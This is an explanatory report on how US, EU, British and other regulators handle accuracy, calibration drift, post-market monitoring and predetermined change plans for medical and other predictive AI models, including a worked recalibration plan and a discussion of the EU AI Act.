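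Makers must also tell FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. Federal rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and those specifications include the claims on a label. What a maker discloses therefore affects what it must later report. A device fails its specifications if the label gives a sensitivity of 84% and it achieves 60%, but a drift in its stated probabilities is much harder to call a malfunction when the label makes no claim about calibration. Makers must separately notify FDA when they correct or withdraw a device to reduce a risk to health, which could include recalibrating a model that had become dangerous.

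Quality-system rules require makers to manage risks, handle complaints and correct the causes of recurring problems. Since February 2026 these rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices. FDA reads them as a basis for monitoring AI after sale, but they do not specify how often to compare predictions with outcomes. The agency generally does not check compliance with the rules when it reviews a 510(k) application.

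Special controls are FDA's most precise tool for moderate-risk devices. They are legally binding conditions that apply to every maker of a given device type. For example, FDA could use one to require regular calibration checks for all software that predicts sepsis. A maker may also seek advance authorisation for specified changes through a predetermined change control plan.

### The Sepsis ImmunoScore

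The FDA created a device type for sepsis prediction in April 2024, when it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route. The software combines up to 22 measurements, including vital signs and blood tests. It gives doctors a score for the patient's risk of sepsis within 24 hours and places the patient in one of four risk categories, from low to very high. The special controls for the new device type cover clinical testing, software validation and labelling.

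Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues (2024), in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, tested the software on 698 patients from hospitals that had not supplied its training data. The AUROC was 0.81 (interval 0.77 to 0.86). The likelihood ratios, by which a doctor should multiply a patient's prior odds of sepsis, were 0.1 for the low category, 0.5 for medium, 2.1 for high and 8.3 for very high.

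A likelihood ratio carries over to a new hospital more easily than a percentage. If 20% of tested patients have sepsis, the prior odds are 0.25, and a result in the very high category raises them to about 2.1, a probability of 67%. If only 5% have sepsis, the same result gives a probability of about 30%. A doctor who knows the local rate can adjust the probability, provided that the measurements relate to the disease in the same way at both hospitals, which was not the case for the coronary model in Innsbruck.

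The published intervals also show how much uncertainty remains after a successful validation. For the very high category, the likelihood ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 4.1 to 17.1, which corresponds to probabilities from 51% to 81% at a prevalence of 20%. As with ADNEX, this is uncertainty about performance, and two patients in the same category may have quite different risks.

### The European Union and Great Britain

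EU law makes more of these duties binding. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires diagnostic devices and devices with a measuring function to be accurate enough for their intended purpose, and makers must state the limits of that accuracy. Instructions for use must describe the device's performance characteristics. The regulation uses "calibration" only to mean adjusting equipment. It does not specifically require makers to show that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, or to give an interval around each output. Its definition of a medical device also lists prediction and prognosis separately from diagnosis, so the maker of a tool that forecasts death within a year could argue that the accuracy requirement does not apply because the tool neither diagnoses nor measures anything.

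After sale, every maker must run a surveillance system that actively and systematically collects data on a device's quality, performance and safety for as long as it is in use. The written plan must include indicators and threshold values for reassessing the balance of benefit and risk. The maker of a risk model could choose the observed-to-expected ratio and investigate whenever it leaves the range 0.8 to 1.25, or it could choose the number of complaints. The regulation leaves the choice to the maker, subject to review by a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to assess devices.

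The plan must also provide for clinical follow-up, which means collecting clinical data from the device in normal use, unless the maker can justify omitting it. This is closer to a duty to check predictions against outcomes than anything in general US law. If surveillance shows that a correction is needed, the maker must carry it out and inform the authorities.

Great Britain adopted similar duties in regulations that took effect on 16 June 2025. They require a surveillance system and a plan for each device, and they shorten the usual deadline for reporting a serious incident. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. The three sets of rules differ most in what a maker must report when nobody has suffered serious harm.

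| Maker's duty | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a death | Within 30 days | Within 10 days | Within 10 days |
| Report other serious incidents | Within 30 days | Usually within 15 days | Usually within 15 days |
| Report a significant rise in less serious incidents | No general duty | Yes, if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk | Yes, on similar terms |
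| Write periodic safety reports | Mainly for devices with premarket approval | Every one or two years for moderate- and high-risk devices | Every one or two years for moderate- and high-risk devices |

The duty to report trends suits drift better than the duty to report single events. EU law treats a deterioration in a device's performance as an incident, and it requires a report if such incidents become significantly more frequent or severe. Steadily worsening calibration could meet that definition even if the maker could not link any one prediction to an injury. But someone has to recognise and record the deterioration before it can count towards a trend, and a model that overstates everyone's risk by a third may generate no recorded incidents.

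### Predictive tools inside record software

Device law does not cover every predictive model used in hospitals. The original Epic Sepsis Model, supplied within electronic record software, reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation. A different US rule, HTI-1, covers tools of this kind. Adopted by the federal health-IT office in January 2024, it requires developers of certified record software to let users see "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to avoid lower payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

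The rule lists 31 attributes for a predictive tool, including its purpose, training data, external validation and measures of validity and fairness. Several deal directly with drift. A developer must describe how, and how often, it monitors the tool's validity over time, how often it updates the tool and how often it corrects performance after identifying a risk. Users should also be able to find results from local data. The rule addresses recalibration more directly than any other binding US text in medicine.

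The rule requires developers to disclose information but not to recalibrate their models. A developer may describe a weak process, and for some attributes, including validity in local data, the software may indicate that no information is available. The rule sets no minimum calibration and would not have stopped a hospital from using a sepsis model with an AUROC of 0.63, but it would have given the hospital a place to look for evidence before turning the model on.

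The health-IT office has proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would remove more than half of the certification criteria, including requirements on clinical decision support, according to ECRI's *AI Resources*. ECRI, a US nonprofit that evaluates medical devices and investigates safety problems, commented on the proposal in February 2026. The source-attribute requirements were still binding then, but a final rule could remove them.

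### What makers disclose in practice

Public summaries of FDA decisions let outsiders check how much makers disclose, and two reviews of almost the same set of devices found large gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined summaries for 691 devices that FDA had cleared by July 2023. Only 22% reported specificity and 24% sensitivity, so at most about a quarter could have included a confidence interval for sensitivity. Nearly half did not state the study design, and 95.5% lacked demographic information.

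Results by subgroup are even rarer, because a maker that does not describe its patients cannot show how well the device works for each group. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) found that the documents for 3.6% of 692 devices reported the race or ethnicity of study participants, and about 82% did not report age. Only 9% of the documents contained a prospective study for surveillance after sale.

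These figures include some devices that sharpen images or measure organs, for which sensitivity may be meaningless. A maker may also have submitted results to the FDA that it left out of the public summary. The reviews end before the 2025 draft, so they cannot show whether makers have since followed its recommendations. They do show that general labelling and summary rules, without specific demands, left hospitals with little information for judging many devices.

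### Recalls and adverse-event reports

Recalls suggest that serious faults are often found early. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a study in *JAMA Health Forum* of 950 devices that FDA authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them (6%) had a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, followed by delay or loss of a function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

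A fault that appears so soon is more likely to be a defect the maker missed than the result of slow change in the patient population. The association's summary points to weak testing before sale, since 510(k) clearance does not require a prospective study in people. The data do not show that drift is rare, however. Many of the devices were only a few years old, so there was little time for drift to occur and less for anyone to notice it. A maker that quietly adjusts a model may also never issue a recall.

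Adverse-event reports are sparser. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports for their 691 devices, of which 458 concerned malfunctions, 30 concerned injuries and one concerned a death. These reports involved 36 devices. The other 95% had none, perhaps because they worked well, few hospitals used them or nobody reported their errors. No one can calculate a rate of harm from these counts without knowing how many patients each device assessed.

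A small survey gives some reason to suspect that AI errors are going unreported. In August 2026 ECRI published answers from 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or risk. Thirty-one percent had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, and 9% reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The respondents were not a random sample, and many of their tools, such as software that writes up consultations, are not medical devices. The 35% who were unsure whether they had encountered an error may matter more, because reporting rules depend on people like them to notice errors.

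### Why gradual miscalibration seldom triggers a report

A model's predicted probabilities can be wrong without any single prediction looking wrong. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk of a complication, but the true risk has risen to 15%. The hospital expects ten complications and sees about 15. Even if the model were right, chance could produce anywhere from about four to 16, so 15 is not clear evidence of a problem. Among 1,000 such patients, there would be about 150 complications instead of the expected 100, far more than chance would explain. But those complications may be spread over several years, many wards and dozens of doctors, none of whom has seen more than a handful.

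Doctors also usually cannot trace an injury to the model's risk estimate. If a patient with a stated 10% risk of a complication suffers it, that does not show the model was wrong, because one in ten such patients should. Even if the model understated the risk, the doctor may also have relied on an examination, a scan or a colleague's advice. A report requires a reason to think that the device contributed to the harm, and a modest error in a probability rarely provides one.

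Prognostic tools pose a further difficulty, according to FDA, because the clinician who reads the prediction may not be the one who later sees the outcome. A doctor in an emergency department may use a risk score to send a patient home, and a different hospital may admit that patient a week later. Neither has both the prediction and the outcome to compare. Automated tools make this problem worse because people have fewer occasions to look at the outputs.

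Makers carry most of the legal obligations, but hospitals hold the data on patient outcomes. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices, but they can choose whether to report a malfunction that harmed nobody. A maker that never receives outcomes from its customers cannot calculate an observed-to-expected ratio, however good its complaint system is. It will hear about a frozen screen within hours, but it may never learn that the predicted event now occurs in 15% of the patients given a 10% risk.

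Reports of individual events are therefore poorly suited to detecting this kind of failure. To find it, someone must collect predictions, outcomes and treatment records in bulk and compare them periodically. EU and British rules provide a legal basis for requiring this, while US law mostly leaves it to the maker's quality system and to special controls.

### FDA's search for a surveillance system

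In autumn 2025, FDA requested comment on better ways to measure how AI devices perform in actual use. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that makers opposed a new framework and wanted the agency to rely on existing quality-system requirements. Their position has some logic, since those requirements already oblige makers to investigate and correct problems. But it does not solve the lack of outcome data, because makers can act only on the information they receive.

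In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association replied on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations. It urged FDA to update adverse-event reporting to capture problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms, according to the trade magazine 24x7. A new category on the reporting form would help staff who already suspect a fault, but it would do little to detect drift that only shows up in pooled data.

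Coleman (2025) argues in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a Paragon Health Institute paper, that FDA built its review system for products with predictable outputs. Coleman thinks validation before sale is still necessary but cannot catch problems that emerge through small changes in data or irregular events. The evidence on calibration supports this. FDA is still developing some of the technical tools for monitoring. Its *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes a research programme to detect changes in a device's inputs, monitor its outputs and explain changes in performance. In August 2026 the agency sought views on monitoring devices that use generative AI (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

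The most concrete step so far is FDA's contract with ECRI to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices, which ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December 2026. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work at a conference two weeks earlier. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build a framework for measuring how devices perform over time where clinicians use them. Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value and named no hospitals.

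*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), a physician's blog post, describes recruitment until March 2027, public dashboards and 12 months of data from participating hospitals. If that timetable is right, results are unlikely before 2028.

The project could supply the pooled comparisons that individual reports cannot, but only if ECRI collects predicted probabilities along with outcomes. A dashboard of alerts and complaints would miss miscalibration, as the present system does. The comparisons also depend on which hospitals join. Hospitals with good data and spare staff are the most likely to volunteer, but a model may drift furthest in small hospitals that have neither. Schabacker advised hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to take a device out of use. The contract does not change who has that authority, because it gives neither makers nor hospitals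 a new legal duty to act on what ECRI finds.

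## When may a medical AI be recalibrated without new approval?

A maker that learns its model overstates risk by a third may not be allowed to correct it immediately. In the United States, a maker generally needs a new 510(k) clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The rule is stricter for devices with premarket approval, for which any change that affects safety or effectiveness normally requires a supplement to the original application. Prediction models that drift are a poor fit for this system because FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains.

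The maker is the first to judge whether a change is significant, and it records minor changes in its own quality system. A recalibration can be minor or significant. An update that lowers a stated 20% to 19.5% would rarely alter anyone's treatment. The prevalence correction for the general practice turned a stated 50% into 17%, which would move many patients across a treatment threshold, so a maker could hardly call it minor. If the change needs a new 510(k), FDA aims to review it within 90 days, not counting the time the maker spends answering questions. Doctors may keep using the uncorrected version in the meantime.

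### The US change plan

Congress created an alternative in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the main federal law on medical devices. A maker can now describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan and ask FDA to authorise the plan together with the device. If FDA agrees, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended purpose. The law also lets FDA set performance requirements for the changes, require updated labelling, and require a notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

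FDA had proposed the idea in 2019. In December 2024 it issued final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explaining how it would apply the new law to AI. The agency reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*), and the 2025 version recommends the same three-part plan.

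Section 515C is binding law, but the guidance is not. Plans are optional, as FDA staff stressed in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for makers. But once a maker starts changing a device under an authorised plan, it has to follow the plan. A departure would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA could seize it or go to court to stop its sale. The maker can still leave the plan unused or file an ordinary submission instead.

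FDA staff said in the webinar that a maker who wants to add a plan to an already cleared device will probably need a new 510(k). A sepsis or stroke model cleared in 2020 would therefore probably need another FDA review before its maker could recalibrate it without seeking approval each time.

### What the plan must contain

The plan opens with a description of modifications, which lists each change and the reason for it. FDA wants only a few changes, each specific enough to test. The maker should state how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will install the updates, and whether every customer will get the same ones.

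The modification protocol then explains how the maker will carry out each change. FDA recommends that it cover four elements:

- **Data management:** where new patient data will come from, how the maker will establish the true outcome, and how it will keep test data away from the people developing the update.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change and what will trigger a change, such as a set quantity of new data or an observed drift.
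- **Performance evaluation:** the measures, statistical tests and acceptance limits, all fixed in advance. The maker should compare the new version with both the original and the latest one.
- **Update procedures:** how the maker will install the update, tell users, monitor the result and, where applicable, return to an earlier version.

If an update falls outside its limits, the maker should record the failure and not release the update. FDA allows a retest when an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

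The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and then of all the changes together. Updates that are harmless individually can interact badly. For example, one might lower all probabilities while another raises the alert threshold, so that the device misses far more patients than it would with either update alone.

FDA recommends that makers use the label to tell users that the device has an authorised plan. After an update, the label should describe what changed, how the maker tested it and how well the device now performs. FDA also asks makers to consider how they will show the version number beside outputs, and whether they will rerun earlier patients' data through the new model. Both matter for a risk score because an update could lower a patient's score from 30% to 20% with no change in their health.

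### Which changes fit

FDA illustrates its policy with six invented devices.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Retraining to cut false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion analysis | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet set specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
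| Ventilator advice | Retraining for one group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| Shoulder ultrasound | Better detection of abnormalities | A new claim about performance in some children |
| Feeding-tube X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more compatible X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |
| Cancer imaging | Faster detection without falling below set accuracy limits | Use in a new patient population or with a different drug dose |

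None of these changes is a simple recalibration, but the guidance could allow one. It mentions that a maker might plan to change "only a certain set of coefficients", and an intercept and a slope are such a set. The ventilator example shows how strictly FDA reads a plan. The maker had permission for the change but lost it by using a different reference standard. A sepsis model's maker could make the same mistake by planning to identify cases from doctors' notes and later using billing codes.

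FDA has also drafted guidance on predetermined change control plans for all medical devices. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) reports that, for 510(k) and De Novo devices, a plan could include changes that significantly modify an existing risk but not changes that may introduce a new one. Recalibration would usually meet this condition because wrong probabilities are an existing risk. The guidance is still a draft, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

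### One update for all hospitals, or one for each

The FDA distinguishes global updates, which are identical on every device, from local ones, which vary by hospital or patient. This distinction determines whether a plan can correct the differences between sites described earlier. Suppose a model predicts 200 deaths at each of two hospitals, but 140 patients die at one and 260 at the other. The predicted and actual totals are both 400, so a global recalibration would change nothing. Each hospital needs its own correction, which a plan that authorises only global updates would not cover.

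FDA accepts local updates in principle. In the ventilator example, the maker installs the retrained model only at the relevant sites, and the new label describes how the model accounts for local experience and prevalence. A plan for local updates should specify which local conditions justify a change, and the label should cover site-specific versions. A maker with 200 hospital customers could have to test, label and monitor 200 versions of the same model. FDA staff urged makers to discuss plans for local updates with the agency before applying, and gave the same advice about updates that install automatically.

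### A worked plan

A hypothetical model predicts death within 30 days of an emergency admission, and its maker wants permission to recalibrate it separately for each hospital. FDA's guidance gives no sample sizes or numerical limits, so all the figures in this example are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The O:E ratio among the hospital's latest 2,000 patients is below 0.8 or above 1.25 |
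| Minimum local sample | Those 2,000 patients, including at least 100 deaths, to calculate the correction, and the next 2,000 to test it |
| Permitted change | A new intercept for that hospital and nothing else |
| Acceptance limits | In the test patients, an O:E ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 and a calibration slope from 0.8 to 1.2 |
| If the update misses a limit | Record the failure, do not install the update, and warn the hospital |
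| Rollback after installation | Withdraw the update if the O:E ratio leaves the range again and the old version does better on the same patients |

One hospital admits 4,000 such patients a year. Over six months the model predicts 200 deaths among 2,000 patients, but 140 occur. The O:E ratio is 0.70, which triggers the plan. A well-calibrated model would fall outside the range by chance in fewer than one check in 500.

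The maker calculates a new intercept, which multiplies every patient's predicted odds of death by about two-thirds and lowers a predicted risk of 20% to roughly 14%. For the next six months, the new version runs in the background while doctors continue to see the old figures. If the death rate stays at 7%, the new version will predict about 140 deaths among the next 2,000 patients. It meets the O:E limit if between 112 and 175 of those patients die.

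Even with a test of this size, a useless correction that left every probability unchanged would meet the O:E limit about 5% of the time. A sound correction would miss it about as often, because the patients used to calculate the correction and those used to test it both vary by chance. With only 1,000 test patients, both error rates would be closer to 12%.

The plan lets the maker skip a regulatory review, but collecting the outcomes still takes a little over a year. A hospital with 800 such admissions a year would need five years to supply 4,000 patients, by which time the correction might be out of date. For small hospitals, a maker could propose pooling data from similar sites, but it would have to show that the sites are similar.

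An acceptance limit that forbids any loss of sensitivity could block a correct recalibration. If doctors act at a stated risk of 15% and an update lowers every probability, fewer patients reach that threshold, so the model's sensitivity there can only fall or stay the same. Limits on sensitivity are a natural choice for retraining a diagnostic tool. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update under an authorised plan to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The retrained version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original. A recalibration plan instead needs limits on calibration and a rule on whether the treatment threshold should move.

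The maker also has to find out whether fewer patients died because doctors acted on the model's warnings, in which case recalibration could do harm. A good plan would require the maker to examine treatment records before calculating a correction, and to stop if treatment might explain the drop in deaths.

Rollback is less reassuring for a recalibrated model than for most software, because the old version's probabilities were already wrong enough to trigger the plan. The illustrative rule therefore allows rollback only if the old version does better than the new one on the same patients. If neither version is acceptable, it may be safer to hide the percentages until the maker has a better correction, which it may have to submit to FDA.

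### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have adopted predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 of them (5.4%). According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 72% of the 43 publicly reported all the recommended elements. Among devices with a plan for notifying users, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, a third on messages in the software and 30% on direct correspondence. A doctor who doesn't reread the instructions could easily miss an update announced only there.

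Radiology has adopted change control plans faster than other fields. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 AI devices with plans in data up to April 2026, 22 of which FDA cleared in 2025. Most planned changes involved retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, or algorithm improvements. The public summaries described neither continuous performance monitoring nor drift thresholds that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may include both, but a hospital comparing products has no way to tell.

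So far, makers seem to use plans mainly to improve their products and sell them to more customers. These figures don't show that local recalibration is common. Some makers may also drop a plan during review, since FDA can authorise a device without one if problems with the plan aren't resolved. One speaker quoted by RAPS said that a maker close to clearance might drop a plan that was attracting many questions and save it for later.

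### Europe, Japan and Canada

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted, has no equivalent of the US plan. For the riskiest devices, the maker needs its notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For most others, the notified body supervises changes through the maker's quality system. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the main EU guidance on significant changes covers only devices still sold under certificates from the older rules. A maker who wants to recalibrate for one hospital therefore has to agree with its notified body on what counts as a routine change. Separately, the AI Act requires no new assessment for changes that a provider planned in advance, but it does not say how detailed the planning must be.

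Japan put its change-plan procedure into law before the United States did. Under the IDATEN system, in force since September 2020, a maker asks the regulator to confirm a plan for later improvements. It can then make each planned change by notifying the regulator instead of applying for a new approval. The regulator therefore has a record of each change, whereas a US maker normally only documents it internally.

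Canada requires makers of higher-risk devices to obtain an amended licence before a significant change. Health Canada's February 2025 guidance lets makers of machine-learning devices include a change plan in a licence application. The plan's contents are much the same as in the United States, because the two countries and the United Kingdom had published joint principles for such plans in 2023.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a wider group of regulators, has now endorsed the same three parts in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The document covers all medical device software, whether or not it uses AI, and explicitly includes local updates. For these, IMDRF suggests that the plan describe how the maker and local health institutions will work together. The document is not binding, and IMDRF warns that some countries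 may not accept plans at all. A maker could therefore have permission to recalibrate a model in the United States and still need a separate decision before making the same correction in Germany.

### Do plans favour large makers?

CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, written by a health lawyer and a healthcare investment adviser, argues that FDA's growing demands over a product's lifetime favour large companies. Hospitals increasingly prefer suppliers with a strong regulatory record and change plan. The article cites estimates that a digital health start-up should budget $75,000 to $250,000 for basic regulatory and security costs, and more than $500,000 if it needs FDA clearance.

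Those figures cover regulation in general, not the specific cost of a plan, which could save a small firm money by replacing several later submissions. Dabek and colleagues found authorisation generally accessible to makers with differing levels of experience. Only about one new AI device in 20 has a plan, so plans cannot yet explain much concentration in the market. The need for data is a more convincing reason for concern. A company that already runs hospitals' record systems can collect predictions and outcomes from thousands of patients a week, while a start-up has to negotiate access with each hospital.

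### When the hospital makes the change

FDA's guidance is for makers and doesn't cover a hospital that adjusts a model itself. But hospitals have good reasons to do so. Epic's second sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at different sites, and a hospital short of nurses may reasonably want fewer alerts than the maker expected. If the label lets users choose a threshold, the hospital is using the device as intended. It is much less clear who is responsible when a hospital's data team recalibrates the scores with its own formula before doctors see them.

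Under EU law, anyone who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's legal obligations. This makes responsibility clearer, but it could also discourage recalibration by the hospitals best placed to notice and correct local errors.

Makers could close part of the gap by letting hospitals adjust thresholds and local corrections within tested limits, and by including the procedure in their plans. The software would also need to log each change. Otherwise, a maker that pools alerts from hospitals with different thresholds could mistake a threshold change by staff for a decline in the model's performance.

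### Do frequent updates escape scrutiny?

FDA does not review each update made under a plan. The maker keeps the evidence in its quality system, where inspectors can ask to see it. A later submission should summarise the updates, but FDA does not intend to reassess whether they were adequate. The public depends more on the maker's own tests when the maker updates a model more often.

*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that the plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model. Comparing each update with the original version also guards against slow decline. If each update were instead compared with the one before and allowed to lose two percentage points of sensitivity, ten updates could lower sensitivity by 20 points. Similarly, a competitor seeking clearance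 by comparison with the device must use the version FDA reviewed, unless a later 510(k) has covered the updates.

Repeated testing is harder to control. In the worked plan, a useless correction had about a 5% chance of meeting the O:E limit. If a maker tried ten such corrections, each on new patients, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that at least one would pass. FDA asks makers how they will stop repeated use of the same test data from biasing results, but it sets no limit on the number of attempts. A maker could address this by reporting every attempt, including failures, to the hospitals that will use the update.

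## What does the EU AI Act require of high-risk systems?

An update to a medical AI in the EU will have to satisfy the AI Act as well as device law. The Act also covers credit scoring, recruitment software and many other uses. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to disclose the system's accuracy, monitor it in use and correct it when it no longer complies. It does not expressly require calibrated probabilities or a confidence level for each output. The provider chooses how to measure accuracy, and that choice largely determines what the provider must monitor and correct later.

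A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including ranking job applicants and judging an individual's creditworthiness. AI in a regulated product is high-risk if product law requires an outside body to assess the product, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act is already in force, but its main duties apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028.

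### What providers must disclose

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires instructions for the deployer. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. The provider must also list any changes it planned at the first assessment and state how often the system needs maintenance, which could include recalibration.

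The instructions must also name known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. A change in prevalence is foreseeable, so a provider that declares what share of positive results are correct should warn that the figure depends on how common the disease is.

*Article 15* requires "appropriate" accuracy and again requires the provider to declare its metrics. Under *Recital 74*, providers should avoid misleading statements when they do so, but recitals only explain a law and are not binding. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues illustrate how an accuracy claim can mislead with the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. If two in every 1,000 moles were melanomas, an app that classified every mole as harmless would also be right 99.8% of the time.

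The provider must justify its choice of metrics in separate technical documentation, which authorities can inspect but deployers have no general right to see. Neither Article 13 nor Article 15 mentions calibration or requires a confidence interval around the declared accuracy. A provider could declare a sensitivity of 84% without telling the deployer whether the margin of error is one percentage point or ten.

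### Does the Act require calibration indirectly?

The case for an implied duty rests on the Act's broad sense of "accuracy" as how well a system performs its intended task. Suppose a company sells a model to estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year. The model assigns each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% risk, but 60 of them default instead of the expected 30. The model has failed at its intended task, even if it ranks borrowers well by risk.

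But the provider writes the description of the task. If it describes the task as sorting applicants from safest to riskiest, the same model may have performed well. An authority could still object if the software shows loan officers "3%", because they will read the figure as a probability whatever the instructions call it. That objection would not apply if the officers saw only each applicant's rank.

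Article 15 also requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but this requirement is too vague to settle whether calibration may drift. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) explains that calling a system robust means little until someone specifies which aspect of its performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand, and the Act specifies neither. EuroSCORE, for example, performed consistently by AUROC but not by calibration.

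*Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the provider to enable the people overseeing a system to interpret its output correctly and to stay aware that they may rely on it too much. A loan officer who reads "3%" as three defaults in 100 has interpreted the number correctly but is still misled if the true rate is 6%. The number itself is wrong, so the problem falls under Article 15. Article 14 does support a more limited duty. A provider that knows its percentages are only rough scores should tell the officer, who otherwise cannot interpret them correctly.

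Article 14 gives weaker support for reporting output confidence. An interval or a warning beside an uncertain prediction could help a doctor decide when to ignore the prediction. But the Act lets the provider choose oversight measures that suit the risk, and an authority might also accept training or a second reader. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should regulate over-reliance itself instead of only requiring awareness of it. Under the current text, a provider can argue that a clear warning in the instructions is enough.

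Authorities would also need a way to check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, with more expensive tests on real users. A checklist could confirm that a system displays a confidence level, but it would take a test with users to find out whether doctors override uncertain predictions more often than reliable ones.

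The implied duty is therefore plausible for a system that is sold to estimate probabilities and shows them to the person making the decision, but the case for it is weak if the system only ranks people or gives a yes-or-no answer. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and a court may hesitate to uphold a fine for missing a calibration target that the law does not state. No court has ruled on this because the duties do not yet apply.

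Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that no single metric or threshold could suit every high-risk use. For example, a melanoma detector that replaces a dermatologist should perform better than one that only supports a general practitioner. This is a good argument against a universal limit on calibration error, but a much weaker one against requiring providers to report calibration wherever a system displays a probability, because a reporting requirement does not set a threshold.

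### The missing standards

The main harmonised standard for Article 15, prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, was still being drafted in January 2026, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. It should explain how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics, and what to document. The researchers expect it to let providers decide which error rates are acceptable, because standards bodies usually avoid such value judgements and experts do not agree on the right levels. Work had also begun on two technical reports, one on computer vision and one on language tasks.

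Tamponi and colleagues found that the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness, a technical report on neural networks. It describes robustness in general terms, as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No developer could guarantee that for a model trained on a finite set of patients or borrowers. The researchers propose adding standards for each field, along with a shared collection of tests that providers could extend. A credit standard could then include a recession as a test condition, and a hospital standard could include a new scanner or a change in prevalence.

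A standard could also settle how providers should express uncertainty. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws the test sample to see how much a performance score varies, and conformal prediction, which gives a range of answers for each case. At a 90% setting, the range should contain the true answer in about 90% of cases, provided that new cases resemble those used to set up the method. When the population drifts, new cases no longer meet that condition, so these ranges need monitoring, as probabilities do.

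The standards were still late in July 2026, when legislators gave the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on when standards and guidance were available, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). If the accuracy standard is not ready by those dates, the duties will apply without it, and each provider will have to defend its own metrics unless the Commission adopts "common specifications" as a substitute.

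### Monitoring after sale

The Act divides monitoring between the provider and the deployer. Article 12 of the amended Act requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system's operation and, where relevant, inform the provider. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

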